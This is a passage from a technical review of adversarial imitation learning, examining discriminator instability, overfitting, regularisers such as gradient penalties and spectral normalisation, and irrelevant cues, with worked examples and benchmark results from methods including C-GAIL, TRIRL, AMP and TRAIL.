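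Proofs that training reaches the expert's policy itself need stronger assumptions. According to *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024), Cai and colleagues (2019) and Yufeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) assume independent samples and linear environments, while *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (2020) assumes a strongly concave objective. Real trajectories violate the independence assumption, because each state depends heavily on the one before it.

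### Trust regions and entropy

A common way to keep the policy from changing too much in one update is a *trust region*, a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. This keeps the oscillation small but doesn't remove it. In the two-action example, a limit of 0.01 allows π(a) to change by about 0.057 near 0.8. If each update maximises the current reward within that limit, π(a) always changes by the full amount, so it ends up moving back and forth across 0.8, never more than about 0.057 away.

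The logit rewards normally shrink as the policy approaches the expert, which makes the policy's steps smaller. Rescaling rewards to a fixed spread, which Sestini and colleagues found helpful, has the side effect of undoing this. With η = 0.5, π(a) would go from 0.5 to 0.731, then 0.894, then 0.624. A learning rate that falls over time can restore the smaller steps.

An entropy bonus discourages the policy from committing to one action too early, but it can also move the point where the loop comes to rest. When the policy matches the expert, every reward is equal, yet the bonus still pushes the policy towards more random choices. With a bonus of weight λ added to the logit reward, the example settles at

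π ∝ p^(1/(1+λ)).

With λ = 0.1, π(a) ends at 0.779 instead of 0.8.

Luo and colleagues prove more generally that, with an entropy term, the state in which the policy equals the expert and D is 1/2 is not an equilibrium of GAIL, so training cannot converge to it even with unlimited data. Without the term, that state is an equilibrium. This result explains bias better than oscillation, since the loop in the example still converges, but to a policy slightly different from the expert's. The bias can also be tiny. With the entropy weight of 0.001 that Ho and Ermon used on Reacher, π(a) in the example would be 0.7998. They set the weight to zero on their other tasks, so the theorem cannot explain any instability there.

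### C-GAIL

Luo and colleagues treat training as a physical system and add a *controller*, a term that pushes the system towards a chosen state. One controller pulls the discriminator's output towards 1/2. Another corrects the policy's update so that it is zero when the policy matches the expert. They prove that, with suitable constants, the system converges if it starts close enough to the point where both conditions hold. Their proof covers only one step of the environment, which lets them treat each state-action pair separately.

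The policy's controller requires the expert's action probabilities, which are what the algorithm is trying to learn. C-GAIL therefore keeps only the discriminator's controller, in the form of a penalty added to the discriminator's loss:

(k/2) · (D − 1/2)², averaged over expert and policy samples.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step setting.

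In the two-action example, the penalty makes the optimal discriminator less confident. With k = 1, the first-round rewards shrink from +0.47 and −0.92 to +0.38 and −0.73. Near the expert's policy, the penalty divides every logit by 1 + k/4, so the loop remains stable for η up to 2 + k/2. A smaller policy step would have the same effect.

When the discriminator learns gradually, too strong a penalty can also slow training. Luo and colleagues' equations describe how small deviations change over training time t. For action b, with no entropy term and the constant terms cancelled, the deviations oscillate and shrink as exp(−0.8t) without the penalty, and as exp(−1.3t) with k = 1. With k = 10 they don't oscillate, but the slowest part shrinks only as exp(−0.36t).

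The main experiments added the penalty to Discriminator-Actor-Critic on five simulated robots, with four demonstrations and five runs per task. The table gives the final return, with its standard deviation across runs, and the number of gradient steps needed to reach 95 per cent of the maximum return:

| Task | Return without penalty | Return with penalty | Steps without | Steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
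| Half-Cheetah | 5,098 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 | 130,000 | 80,000 |
| Hopper | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 | 510,000 | 60,000 |
| Reacher | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Ant | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 | 920,000 | 340,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 | 430,000 | 410,000 |

Speed improved greatly on Hopper and hardly at all on Walker2d, but the spread between runs fell on every task. Luo and colleagues also report that the swings during training shrank about tenfold on Ant and more than threefold on Walker2d. The policy also visited states closer to the expert's, with less than half the Wasserstein distance on all five tasks by the end of training.

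Adding the penalty to the original GAIL made training faster and steadier for values of k from 0.1 to 10. It also raised the average score over ten runs on four of five Atari games. The score on Hero rose from 13,943 to 23,913, compared with the expert's 27,814, while Seaquest's fell from 1,474 to 1,389. On Pong, both versions stayed near zero, far below the expert's 21.

The penalty also reduced the spread between runs of a variant that uses a diffusion model as its discriminator, but it lowered two of the four scores. On Ant the return fell from 5,143 to 4,207, which may be an improvement for an imitation method because it is closer to the expert's 4,228.

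### Trust Region IRL

C-GAIL keeps the local reward but softens it, while Diwan and colleagues replace it with a reward that the policy can safely optimise in full. In the example, a policy that fully maximises the current logit always chooses a single action, whereas one that maximises log p plus entropy stays at p, however long training continues.

Classical maximum-entropy IRL also learns such a reward, but at the cost of a full reinforcement-learning problem per round. Trust Region IRL, or TRIRL, avoids this cost by adjusting the reward to fit the policy. It starts each round with a matched pair, a reward r and the policy π that is optimal for r plus entropy, and then takes these steps:

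1. Train a discriminator on expert and policy samples. Its logit estimates log(ρ_E/ρ_π), the log-ratio of the two occupancy measures.
2. Form a provisional reward r̃ = (1 − ε) · r + ε · β · logit, where ε is the step size and β sets the weight of imitation relative to entropy.
3. Improve the policy on r̃ within a trust region around π. The solution comes with a multiplier m, which is larger when the trust region holds the policy back more.
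4. Shorten the reward step to ε/(1 + m) and recompute the reward from r.

The new policy is exactly optimal for the corrected reward. To see why, write the trust region as a penalty m · KL(π_new, π). Maximising r̃ plus entropy minus this penalty is the same as maximising

(r̃ + m log π) / (1 + m)

plus entropy. Because π was optimal for r, log π equals r plus reward shaping, which doesn't affect the best policy. Replacing log π with r gives the reward from step 4.

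In the two-action example with β = 10 and ε = 0.2, training starts from zero reward and a policy that chooses a with probability 0.5. The provisional rewards are +0.94 for a and −1.83 for b, and the best policy for them chooses a with probability 0.94, well above the expert's 0.8. With m = 3, the trust region stops the policy at 0.667. The corrected step size is 0.05, which gives rewards of +0.24 and −0.46, and the best policy for those rewards also chooses a with probability 0.667. Training eventually settles at 0.779 because entropy still has some influence at β = 10, and larger values of β bring the result closer to 0.8. At that point the rewards still differ by 1.26, so they could be used to train a new policy.

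Diwan and colleagues claim that every round improves the objective. Their proof shows that the reward moves in a direction of improvement, which guarantees progress only if the step is small enough. The proof also assumes exact density ratios and exactly optimal policies, whereas TRIRL estimates the ratios with a network and updates the policy with PPO. Its main version also departs slightly from the theory by enforcing the trust region separately in every state and using the largest multiplier.

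Diwan and colleagues tested the methods on five simulated robots and three harder tasks, one with a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot and two with a humanoid Unitree G1 that had to walk and run. Most tasks had 30 demonstrations. The humanoid learned from about 35 motion-capture recordings of walking and nine of running, which did not include the actions. Each method was tuned separately and run 20 times per task. On a scale where the expert scores 1, the average over the middle half of the results was 0.79 for TRIRL, 0.33 for GAIL and 0.17 for AIRL. A version of TRIRL with a preset weight on its KL penalty, which is closer to the theory, scored 0.63 but did poorly on the humanoid.

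Neither adding the same trust-region method to GAIL nor averaging several recent discriminators without correcting the reward produced similar results, which supports the claim that the correction matters. The size of the advantage is less certain because the adversarial baselines were weak. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, which used a different expert and implementation, the original GAIL covered 88 per cent of the distance between a random policy and the expert on Ant.

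Diwan and colleagues also froze the learned rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch, using a version of TRIRL whose reward is linear in a set of features. In the original environments, these policies scored between 0.36 and 0.98, compared with 0.08 to 0.35 for AIRL. TRIRL scored 0.96 to AIRL's 0.06 in the flipped maze, and 0.89 to 0.42 on the disabled ant. On Hopper, however, AIRL scored higher during the original training, 0.68 to 0.49.

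TRIRL takes more computation than GAIL. On Ant, TRIRL with 100 stored discriminators took 82 seconds per million environment steps and used 2.5 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 51 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes for GAIL. With a single stored discriminator, TRIRL took 71 seconds, used 0.9 gigabytes, and still outperformed the baselines.

### Losing expert performance after reaching it

A policy that has matched the expert can get worse again if training continues. In *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, Li, Huang and Su (2025) found this with their earlier method IQ-MPC, which plans with a *world model*, a network that predicts the consequences of actions in a compressed representation of the state. The critic in IQ-MPC takes the place of a separate discriminator. It learns to give expert behaviour higher values than the policy's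 behaviour, while the policy learns to raise the values its own behaviour receives.

IQ-MPC failed after long training on two simulated tasks, making a cheetah run and making a dog stand, despite a gradient penalty that limits how sharply the critic's output can change. On three other tasks, with a hopper, a walker and a humanoid, it did about as well as the new method. Each result comes from only three runs, and the evidence for the decline is a set of training curves. This evidence shows that adversarial imitation can lose expert-level performance, but not how often this happens or whether GAIL would fail on the same tasks.

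Li and colleagues' alternative, CDRED, estimates how common a state-action pair is in the expert's data instead of training a classifier. It starts with five networks that have random, fixed weights. A predictor network learns to reproduce their outputs on the expert's data, so its error is small for familiar pairs and large for unfamiliar ones. A second predictor does the same for the policy's past behaviour. Apart from a scale factor, the reward is

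r = −0.8 · (expert predictor's error) + 0.2 · (behaviour predictor's error).

The expert part of the reward draws the policy towards the demonstrations, and a smaller part encourages it to try something new. Only the smaller part depends directly on what the policy has been doing, so the reward doesn't have to reverse when the policy overshoots. The reward still changes somewhat during training because the world model's representation changes.

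CDRED kept its performance on the cheetah and dog tasks. On six robot-arm tasks with 100 demonstrations each, it succeeded 81 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 79 per cent for IQ-MPC. Five demonstrations were enough for it to reach expert level on the cheetah task and one arm task.

Li and colleagues cite CDRED's smaller gradients as further evidence of stability. Its average gradient norm on the cheetah task was 0.34, compared with 131.7 for IQ-MPC. But the two methods have different loss functions, which affects gradient size. And IQ-MPC failed on the cheetah task but performed well on the hopper and walker tasks, where its gradients were more than twice as large.

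CDRED's reward is steadier, but it lacks the correction that brings an adversarially trained policy to the expert's frequencies. In the two-action example, the expert chooses b a fifth of the time, but the expert's part of CDRED's reward always favours a, the more common action in the expert's data. A policy that maximised that part alone would never choose b. This may not matter for a robot arm that only has to close a box, but it matters when the aim is to reproduce the full range of the expert's behaviour.

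## When the discriminator separates the two sources too easily

In the two-action example, the expert and the policy choose between the same two actions, so even the best discriminator is never certain. But a simulated humanoid's state may consist of a hundred numbers, and an untrained policy may never produce a state that resembles a demonstration. A flexible classifier can then tell the two sources apart almost perfectly, but its score no longer shows which of the policy's mistakes are worse.

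### Two mistakes, one much worse

Suppose an expert driver always stays 30 metres behind the car in front. The policy follows at 20 metres in 80 per cent of its samples and at 5 metres in the other 20 per cent. As an extreme case of a flexible classifier, give the discriminator a separate logit for each distance, starting at zero. The table shows the results of gradient descent after a short and a long training run, with length measured as the learning rate times the number of steps:

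| Distance | Expert's share | Policy's share | D, length 100 | Logit, length 100 | D, length 10,000 | Logit, length 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 100% | 0% | 0.990 | +4.57 | 0.9999 | +9.21 |
| 20 m | 0% | 80% | 0.013 | −4.34 | 0.0001 | −8.99 |
| 5 m | 0% | 20% | 0.052 | −2.90 | 0.0005 | −7.60 |

The discriminator classifies every sample correctly, yet it scores following at 5 metres, the more dangerous mistake, higher than following at 20 metres. The expert never makes either mistake, and each training step lowers a mistake's logit in proportion to how often the policy makes it. The policy follows at 20 metres four times as often as at 5, so the logit for 20 metres falls faster, and the gap between the two settles at log 4, or about 1.39. The optimal logit is log p − log q, where p is the expert's frequency and q is the policy's. Since p is zero for both mistakes, only q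 can separate them. A policy trained on these logits would start following at 5 metres more often.

With D or −log(1 − D) as the reward, both mistakes receive less than 0.001 after the long training run, so the policy gets almost no signal. When rewards are equal, as they are at the training loop's equilibrium, they give no policy gradient except for survival bias in tasks where episodes can end early.

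If the two distributions a discriminator compares do not overlap, or lie on thin surfaces that do not line up, some discriminator has perfect accuracy and zero slope at every sample. Arjovsky and Bottou proved this for generative adversarial networks in 2017, and *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) applies it to imitation. An image generator stops improving because it learns from that slope, whereas a policy learns from the scores themselves and is harmed when its samples all score alike. Discriminators that judge whole trajectories are especially prone to this problem because a policy rarely reproduces an entire demonstration.

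### Memorising the demonstrations

A discriminator can be correct to separate the two sources perfectly. The driver's policy never follows at 30 metres, and more recordings of the expert would not change that. *Overfitting*, by contrast, is an error in which the discriminator memorises the particular recordings instead of learning the patterns common to the expert's behaviour.

If the policy already drives exactly like the expert, the correct output is 1/2 everywhere. But in traffic where no two states are identical, a discriminator that had memorised 500 recorded state-action pairs could output 1 for those pairs and 0 for everything else, including new recordings of the same expert. Demonstrations held back from training can therefore show why the discriminator separates the two sources so easily. They score high if the sources really differ and low if the discriminator has memorised its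 data. Collecting more demonstrations helps only if the problem is memorisation.

Datasets of 500 pairs are realistic. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) used ten demonstrations of about 1,000 steps each and kept every twentieth step, a common way to make the benchmark harder.

### Tests on adversarial motion priors

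Peng and colleagues introduced *adversarial motion priors* (AMP) in 2021 to train simulated characters to move like people in motion-capture recordings. Like GAIfO, AMP compares pairs of successive states and needs no recorded actions. Its reward can be added to a task reward, for example to make a character reach a target while walking in the recorded style.

Diwan and colleagues ran three tests on AMP's discriminator with a walking humanoid. To see how steady the reward is, they stopped updating the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples and kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the unchanged policy varied widely, though less for policies that had trained longer. Some of this variation must come from the policy's random actions and starting poses, and the test has no fixed reward for comparison.

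For the smoothness test, they trained AMP as usual and scored expert samples after adding disturbances of increasing size. The average score fell as the samples moved away from the recordings, as a useful reward should. But at every distance the standard deviation was large compared with the average, so the scores of individual samples were unreliable.

The test of perfect separation used policies frozen after 0.5, 2 and 5 million samples. A discriminator retrained on each policy's motions and 74 expert clips reached 100 per cent accuracy within 75 iterations. Its slope quickly fell to zero, and so did its scores for the policy's motions. These policies were early in training, since a full walking run took 60 million environment steps. Freezing the policy also gives the discriminator a larger advantage than it would normally have when the two train together.

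NEAR, an alternative to adversarial training, learns its reward before the policy starts training. It adds random noise to expert samples at 50 levels and trains a network to estimate how close a noisy sample is to the original data. Heavy noise spreads the data so widely that even a poor policy gets a useful score. As the policy improves, NEAR switches to lower noise levels, which reward closer imitation.

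Over five runs per motion, the two methods had the following average pose errors in metres, with standard deviations between runs:

| Motion | Expert clips | AMP | NEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.51 ± 0.15 |
| Running | 26 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.17 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | 0.37 ± 0.05 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.82 ± 0.09 | 0.94 ± 0.15 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.41 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.39 |
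| Spin kick | 1 | 0.58 ± 0.10 | 0.78 ± 0.05 |

AMP had the lower error on four motions and varied less between runs on five, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its training is less stable. NEAR came closer to the expert's smoothness of movement on four motions. NEAR was clearly weaker with a single clip, probably because training a classifier takes less data than estimating the whole distribution. AMP had a gradient penalty in this comparison, so the results do not show how an unregularised discriminator would have performed. Diwan and colleagues say they cannot explain why adversarial methods work so well despite these problems. They suggest that the changing inputs may keep the discriminator from becoming perfect.

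### Changing the loss, the inputs or the schedule

A *gradient penalty* limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change between similar samples. In the version that Blondé and colleagues study, the discriminator's loss becomes

L + λ · average of (|∇D| − k)²,

where ∇D is the slope of D with respect to the state and action, k is the target slope and λ is the weight of the penalty. The average usually runs over random points on straight lines between expert and policy samples. Penalising only slopes above k worked about as well, so what matters is the upper limit.

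In the driving example, suppose D may change by at most 0.03 per metre. The best discriminator then outputs 0.72 at 30 metres, 0.42 at 20 metres and 0 at 5 metres. The score at 20 metres can be at most 0.3 below the expert's score at 30 metres, while the score at 5 metres can fall to 0. The discriminator still classifies every sample correctly with a threshold of 1/2, but it now scores the mistake at 20 metres above the worse one at 5 metres.

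*Spectral normalisation* bounds the discriminator's slope without an extra loss term. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. With common activation functions, the network's outputs for any two inputs then differ by no more than the inputs do. This bounds the slope everywhere, whereas a gradient penalty limits it only near the points where training measures it.

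Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs makes the two sources overlap. With Gaussian noise of 10 metres on every following distance, the optimal D is 0.67 at 30 metres, 0.41 at 20 and 0.09 at 5. These values are close to the result of limiting the slope. Too much noise would hide differences that the policy still has to learn.

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018) puts the noise inside the network. An encoder turns each sample into a random code, and the discriminator has to classify the sample from the code alone. An additional loss term keeps the average information in the code below a chosen limit:

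L + β · (average KL divergence of the codes from a fixed distribution − limit).

The weight β increases when the codes carry more information than the limit allows and decreases when they carry less. The imitation version, VAIL, learned movements such as running from raw video and substantially outperformed earlier adversarial methods. Combining the bottleneck with AIRL also produced rewards that could train policies in new settings.

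*Label smoothing* changes the discriminator's targets. Blondé and colleagues replaced the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, so the optimal output for a sample that only the expert produces is the average, 0.95. The policy's labels stay at 0, so in the driving example the optimal output is still 0 for both mistakes. Raising the policy's labels to 0.1 would give both mistakes an optimal output of 0.1, which doesn't rank them either. Smoothing limits the discriminator's confidence, but any ranking of the mistakes has to come from how the network generalises.

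Another option is to change the training schedule instead of the loss. The discriminator can train less often than the policy, use a lower learning rate, or pause whenever its accuracy passes a threshold. The last of these is also used in language-model training. These changes keep the scores from becoming extreme, but they would not correct their order in the driving example, where the more common mistake has the lower score even after a very short run.

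### What a bounded slope does for the critic

A discriminator that overfits can leave narrow peaks in the reward around the recorded expert samples. According to Blondé and colleagues, an algorithm that adds up measured rewards over a long trajectory averages out a single peak, but a critic that learns from its own estimates can turn the peak into a falsely high value estimate. The policy then moves towards the peak.

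They argue that a reward with a bounded slope gives a value function with a bounded slope. Suppose the reward changes by at most δ per unit of distance between two state-action pairs, and one step of the environment and policy stretches that distance by at most a factor c. After t steps the rewards can differ by at most δcᵗ per unit of initial distance. Adding the discounted terms gives a bound on the value's slope of

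δ · (1 + γc + γ²c² + …) = δ / (1 − γc), if γc < 1.

With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 9δ for c = 0.9 and 100δ for c = 1. For c = 1.02, the sum grows without limit as the horizon gets longer. This can happen when a robot is about to fall, because a slight difference in posture soon becomes a large one. Blondé and colleagues give a smaller bound, but they wrongly assume in their proof that the square of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the squares. For example, (1 + 1)² is 4, while 1² + 1² is 2. The error does not affect their qualitative point that the value's slope has no limit if the reward's slope has none.

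The experiments used an *off-policy* version of GAIL, which relies on stored samples and a critic, as Discriminator-Actor-Critic does. Without a gradient penalty, the simulated robots earned almost no reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly, and adding label smoothing helped considerably, but the scores stayed far below the expert's. With the gradient penalty, performance came close to the expert's, and label smoothing added little. The penalty made a substantial difference on every task except the easiest, balancing a double pendulum.

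The original on-policy GAIL, which trains on fresh samples, reached peak performance without the penalty. The penalty sped up learning on Hopper, Walker2d and the humanoid, and slowed it on Ant and HalfCheetah. This fits the explanation based on the critic, though the two versions also differ in the data that trains the discriminator. The poor results with spectral normalisation are harder to explain, because that method also bounds the slope.

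### Half a million trained agents

Blondé and colleagues concluded that the penalty was necessary in their setting, where they mostly held the other training choices fixed. A year later, in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) varied more than 50 choices at once and trained over 500,000 agents. They covered four reinforcement-learning algorithms, seven ways of regularising the discriminator and ten tasks. Five tasks involved making simulated robots walk or run, and the other five involved using a simulated hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail.

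They drew each setting at random and compared options by the 95th percentile of performance among the agents that used each one. This is roughly what a user could expect from trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best. They averaged performance over all of training, so faster learning also raises the score.

Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty did only slightly worse, about as well as *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights. Dropout and weight decay are standard in supervised learning, but Orsini and colleagues had not seen them in earlier work on adversarial imitation. They needed unusually strong settings, such as dropping half the inputs and three quarters of the hidden activations.

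The agents did very well without explicit regularisation on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, four of the tasks on which Blondé and colleagues had found the gradient penalty essential. The discriminator's learning rate may explain much of the disagreement. Without regularisation, the best rate was 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. With a gradient penalty or spectral normalisation, the discriminator's rate mattered much less.

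In a revised version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also limit the slope, though less directly. That may explain why those two methods work, but not the good results without regularisation, unless slow training also keeps the slope low. The evidence supports controlling the discriminator in some way, but doesn't show that a gradient penalty is necessary.

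Several choices outside the discriminator's loss also had large effects:

- Rescaling the observations to a common mean and spread often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement-learning algorithm. It helped on some tasks and did harm on others.
- Off-policy algorithms needed far fewer environment steps than PPO.
- When episodes could end early, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas until the discriminator also judged the absorbing state. The advantage then disappeared, so much of it had come from survival bias.
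- Discriminators with a single hidden layer gave the best results on every task.
- Subtracting log π inside the discriminator, as AIRL does, lowered performance, mainly in combination with the off-policy algorithm SAC. AIRL's shaping term made little difference. Neither result counts against AIRL as a way to learn transferable rewards, which the study did not test.

Starting from a policy trained by behaviour cloning helped only slightly on most tasks. The cloned policy usually got worse soon after adversarial training began, because the new discriminator and critic still gave random scores.

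### Artificial and human demonstrations

Most benchmarks take their demonstrations from another trained policy. For the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues also used demonstrations recorded from people, and several conclusions changed. AIRL's logit reward worked best with artificial demonstrations, while −log(1 − D) worked best with human ones. Human demonstrations needed stronger regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates, which suggests that the discriminator memorises their peculiarities more easily. Giving the discriminator the actions usually helped with artificial demonstrations but hurt with human ones.

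The best regulariser also changed, from spectral normalisation to *positive-unlabelled* training. This method treats the policy's samples as a mixture that may contain expert-like behaviour, so the discriminator doesn't have to reject all of them. Blondé and colleagues had found that it failed on all their tasks, every one of which used artificial demonstrations.

People pause to think, and their next action may depend on more than the current state. In these recordings they also decided when a task was finished, whereas the policy's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The policy may therefore have been unable to match the recordings exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this favours the reward −log(1 − D), because the Jensen–Shannon divergence it corresponds to never exceeds log 2, while the reverse KL divergence for the logit reward can be infinite.

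The study included only two human tasks, too few to tell which of these differences are typical of people and which come from the fixed episode length. Its results still show that a configuration tuned on artificial demonstrations may be a poor choice for human ones.

### Later discriminators and rewards without one

All of Orsini and colleagues' agents used adversarial training, so their study could not show whether adversarial training was worth using. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation methods in the same setup. Their main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods.

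A reward without a discriminator can be just as uninformative. *Random expert distillation*, the method that CDRED extends, computes the reward from the expert predictor's error alone, as exp(−σ · error), where σ is a scale factor. Li and colleagues point out that this reward is close to zero when the policy starts far from the expert. With σ = 1, an error of 10 gives a reward of 0.00005, and an error of 12 gives 0.000006. CDRED adds its estimate of the policy's own behaviour partly to provide a signal when the policy is this far from the expert.

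Blondé and colleagues found the opposite problem when they tested random expert distillation. Once the policy roughly resembled the expert, it received almost the same reward for everything it did, and its performance levelled off on every task. The policy stayed upright until the time limit but got no closer to matching the expert. An adversarial discriminator would have kept training on the remaining differences.

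*Diffusion-based discriminators* keep the adversarial loop but replace the ordinary classifier with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from samples and makes smaller errors on samples like those it has learned to reconstruct. The discriminator's score is based on these errors, so it depends on how well a sample fits the overall pattern of expert behaviour the model has learned. DiffAIL and DIFO, both from 2024, work this way, and DIFO needs no recorded actions. Diwan and colleagues call both methods' results impressive but expect them to be unstable like other adversarial methods, though they tested neither. Luo and colleagues' experiments with C-GAIL offer some support for this expectation, since their penalty reduced the spread between runs even with a diffusion-based discriminator.

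Newer experiments have not identified a best regulariser either. In Chirra and colleagues' MinAtar tests, GAIL did better with no regulariser than with several of those tried.

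## When the discriminator learns irrelevant differences

Regularisation limits how sharply the discriminator separates the two sources, but it doesn't control which differences it uses. The discriminator can lower its loss by using any feature that is more common in one source than in the other. A mark on the expert's camera lens works as well as a safe following distance, and often better, because it appears in almost every frame.

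### How an irrelevant cue enters the reward

Suppose a speck of dust on the lens shows up in 99 per cent of the expert's frames and 1 per cent of the policy's. The expert keeps a safe distance in 90 per cent of frames, the policy in 60 per cent. If dust and distance are independent within each source, the optimal logit is the sum of one term for each:

| Feature of the frame | Contribution to the logit |
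|---|---|
| Safe distance | log(0.90/0.60) = +0.41 |
| Too close | log(0.10/0.40) = −1.39 |
| Dust | log(0.99/0.01) = +4.60 |
| No dust | log(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 |

Nearly all the policy's frames are free of dust, so they score −4.19 at a safe distance and −5.98 when the car is too close. The 1.79 gap would be the same without the dust cue. With the logit as the reward and episodes of fixed length, the cue would do no harm, because the policy cannot influence it. If episodes can end early, though, losing 4.60 at every step gives the policy a strong reason to end them. With GAIL's −log(1 − D) as the reward, the cue shrinks the advantage of a safe distance from 0.69 to 0.013.

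These figures assume an optimal discriminator, and a trained one may never learn the distance term. Once the discriminator can use the dust to identify a frame with 99 per cent confidence, that frame's weight in the gradient is only 0.01, which leaves little training signal for learning anything else.

The policy can change other cues through its behaviour. If the expert drove only on sunny days, a policy that chooses its own route can raise its reward by avoiding shade. If the human demonstrators paused to think, the policy gets more reward by pausing in the same places. In both cases it optimises its resemblance to the recordings, even where that makes it worse at the task.

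*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) points out that the problem grows as training succeeds. Early on, the discriminator can use either relevant or spurious features. As the policy improves, the relevant features become less predictive and the discriminator has to rely on the spurious ones. In the example, once the policy keeps a safe distance 90 per cent of the time, only the dust still distinguishes the expert from the policy. An image generator could learn to draw the dust, since it controls every pixel, but a robot's policy can't control the lighting or where objects start.

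Discriminators that work on images are the most likely to learn irrelevant differences. *Injective State-Image Mapping facilitates Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chaudhury, Kimura and colleagues, 2018) proves that comparing images is equivalent to comparing the underlying states if every state produces a different image. The proof assumes that states map to images in the same way for the expert and the learner. If the expert has a different camera angle, body or background, that assumption fails and the discriminator can tell identical states apart. The opposite failure occurs when an object hides the robot, so that different states look the same. The paper's tests on simulated robots used matching environments for the expert and the learner. With 25 demonstrations, the video method scored 5,606 on Walker2d and 2,812 on Hopper, while GAIL, which had the states and actions, scored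 5,597 and 3,734.

### Constraining the discriminator

Żołna and colleagues studied the problem on two simulated robot arms that had to lift, stack and insert objects. People controlled the arms remotely to record 100 demonstrations per task. The discriminator received single camera frames and sensor readings, but not actions, and the reward was −log(1 − D).

Ordinary GAIL learned to lift a red block reasonably well, but it failed when two irrelevant blocks were added. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 demonstrations. General-purpose regularisation is a poor remedy because a useful discriminator must still detect the red block's position in the image while ignoring only the other two blocks. Spectral normalisation helped slightly but still failed with the extra blocks.

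Their method, TRAIL, needs examples that differ *only* in irrelevant ways. The researchers collect a *constraining set* from each source, most simply the first ten frames of every episode, when neither the person nor the policy has done anything yet. Any success at telling these frames apart must come from a spurious cue. The discriminator maximises

G(expert, policy) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(early expert, early policy),

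where G is the usual classification objective. The indicator 1[…] is one when the discriminator classifies at least half of a balanced sample of early frames correctly, and zero otherwise. While it is one, training pushes the discriminator to get the early frames wrong, so it unlearns whatever cue it was using. Switching the term off below one half keeps the discriminator from learning the same cue in reverse.

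The designer only has to supply frames in which nothing relevant happens, without listing the possible cues. Frames from a random policy run in both settings worked about as well as early frames. Using one to 20 early frames worked, but performance declined with more, presumably because later frames contain some of the task. The method cannot remove a cue that appears only later in an episode, such as a person's way of moving, and Żołna and colleagues accept that suitable sets of frames may be impossible to construct for some tasks. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) adapts the constraint to learning from a fixed dataset and also uses the first ten steps.

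TRAIL's second change, *actor early stopping*, restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the policy's data, so the discriminator can still use success to identify the expert. Training no longer matches the policy to the expert exactly, because the discriminator's data leaves out some of what the policy would do.

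The scores below are approximate and out of 200, and each is the best average reached within 12 hours of training. *Augmentation* means randomly changing the images' brightness, contrast, cropping and rotation.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
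| Lift with extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

The constraint helped on the harder task, but only when combined with augmentation. TRAIL matched the human demonstrators on all four main tasks, while GAIL with early stopping always did worse and failed completely at insertion. When the researchers changed the colour of the expert's gripper to imitate wear on a real robot, GAIL's performance dropped, while TRAIL's stayed above the expert's. The researchers ran all of these experiments in simulation, where they could introduce one cue at a time.

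### Stable training, poor play

A discriminator can also fail by learning too little. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) tested GAIL on Klask, a tabletop game in which two players each use a magnet under the board to move a peg and try to knock a ball into the other's goal. The state contains the positions and velocities of the ball and both pegs (12 numbers), and an action is a velocity command for one peg.

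GAIL trained for about five million steps, and by the usual signs training went well. The discriminator's accuracy stayed between 55 and 60 per cent, and its loss stayed around 0.68, close to the 0.69 (log 2, averaged over both classes) of a discriminator that always outputs 1/2. Yet the policy drifted passively towards the centre of the board, and its peg fell into its own goal in 20 per cent of episodes, compared with 16 per cent for behaviour cloning. It scored slightly more often, with 0.116 goals per episode against 0.102. These figures come from one trained policy per method, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

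To test what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues took transitions from the expert and changed only the distance between peg and ball. The logit fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had learned that staying near the ball is typical of the expert. This feature is relevant, and the expert's training had rewarded it. But over the whole range the logit fell only from 0.09 to 0.00, which lowers D from 0.52 to 0.50. With GAIL's formula, moving from the farthest point to the ball would raise the reward per step only from 0.69 to 0.74.

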